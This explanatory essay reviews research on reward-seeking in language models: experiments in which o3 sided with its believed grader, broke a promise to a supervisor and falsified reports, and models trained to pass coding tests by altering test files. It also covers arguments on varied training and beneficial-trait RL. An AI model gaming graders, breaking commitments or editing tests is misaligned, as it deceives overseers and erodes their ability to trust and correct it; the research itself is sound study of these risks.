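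Some evidence now exists on whether agents learn what their developers want or what their graders reward. A grader here is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training or in a test. What developers want and what graders reward usually agree, so good behaviour doesn't show which one a model follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders.

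"Reward-seeking" here means behaviour that depends on the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) illustrates how this differs from reward hacking with a model that could cheat on a programming test but solves the problem honestly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. The model is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and its reason for behaving well may not last.

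The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in code and company leaders who preferred double ones. For the other, the preferences were reversed. Let $R_1$ be how often the first copy used single marks and $R_2$ how often the second did. The measure is

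$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. Putting the two in conflict was essential. When the documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the company's leaders. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

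They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two. The models' choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed much less, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

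Quotation marks have little to do with values, so another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
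| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described the company's leaders as preferring the opposite. On the log scale above, the difference is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. In one transcript, it recalled that the leaders treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned about how its work would probably be graded, and broke the promise anyway. Results were similar in a second test, where the model could succeed by falsifying regulatory reports.

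Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the effect in two models, which had learned to pass programming tests by altering the test files. On short programming tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

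Christiano's approval-directed agent should side with its overseer, who is the person whose values matter. These graders were only automated stand-ins for people, and the late version of o3 had learned to put the graders' standards above those of the people they stood for. Developers can't easily train this away, because a model that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward and gives them nothing to penalise.

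The study covers one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it with the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and found no such effect. Either this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, or the method doesn't always detect it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative finding on a new model would be hard to interpret.

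This case also involved nothing that o3's overseers couldn't understand, since anyone can see that breaking the promise was dishonest. The results are indirectly relevant to stronger agents, because developers are most likely to rely on automatic graders for work that people can't judge, where nobody would notice the difference.

### Whether more varied training helps

When an agent learns the wrong goal, the usual remedy is to train it in more varied situations, where the wrong goal earns less reward. That may not work for reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue for the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start.

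For example, suppose training consists of 10,000 updates, spread evenly across the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets about 1,000 updates if there are 10 kinds, but only about 10 if there are 1,000. The strategy "work out what the grader wants" is useful on every kind, so it can benefit from all 10,000 updates in either case.

The count applies equally to other general strategies, such as working out what the developers want or reasoning carefully, which are also useful everywhere. Variety favours reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but it favours reward-seeking over good intentions only if the grader and the developers sometimes disagree, or if the agent finds reward-seeking first. Testing such arguments requires measuring what training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework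 for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. The tests support using the framework to account for changes in traits, but they provide little evidence about an agent whose graders can no longer follow its work.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Since nobody can supervise an agent in every situation, its values have to carry over from the situations where somebody did. Reinforcement learning can spread good behaviour beyond the cases it covers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote the conversations and the criteria for a good response to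 each. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment and benefit, and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

In the clearest test of carry-over, a model whose special data covered only health improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including ones for deception and cheating in code. In a reverse test, a model whose special data left out health and science did better than the comparison model on 9 of 10 health evaluations. The training also made models harder to corrupt. After the researchers deliberately trained one to give unsafe medical advice, it kept more of its good behaviour than the comparison model did.

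Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that broad traits lie behind many separate behaviours, and their data give this modest support. If a single trait were responsible, models that did well on one alignment evaluation should do well on the others. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between evaluations was only 0.11, which is weak but clearly above chance.

A harder problem is that a reward-seeking model could score better on all these evaluations by getting better at recognising what graders of good behaviour want. Højmark and colleagues raise this problem for alignment tests in general. The resistance to harmful training is some evidence that this isn't happening, but testing it would require changing the model's beliefs about its graders, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

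*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) independently reproduced the OpenAI study's main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using its own data because OpenAI's was not public. The effects were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that newer models had less room to improve and that the training data wasn't good enough to teach them anything. If so, the overseer also limits training in values, and this limit matters more for stronger agents, because the people or models that write the examples and criteria have to recognise better behaviour than the agent already shows.
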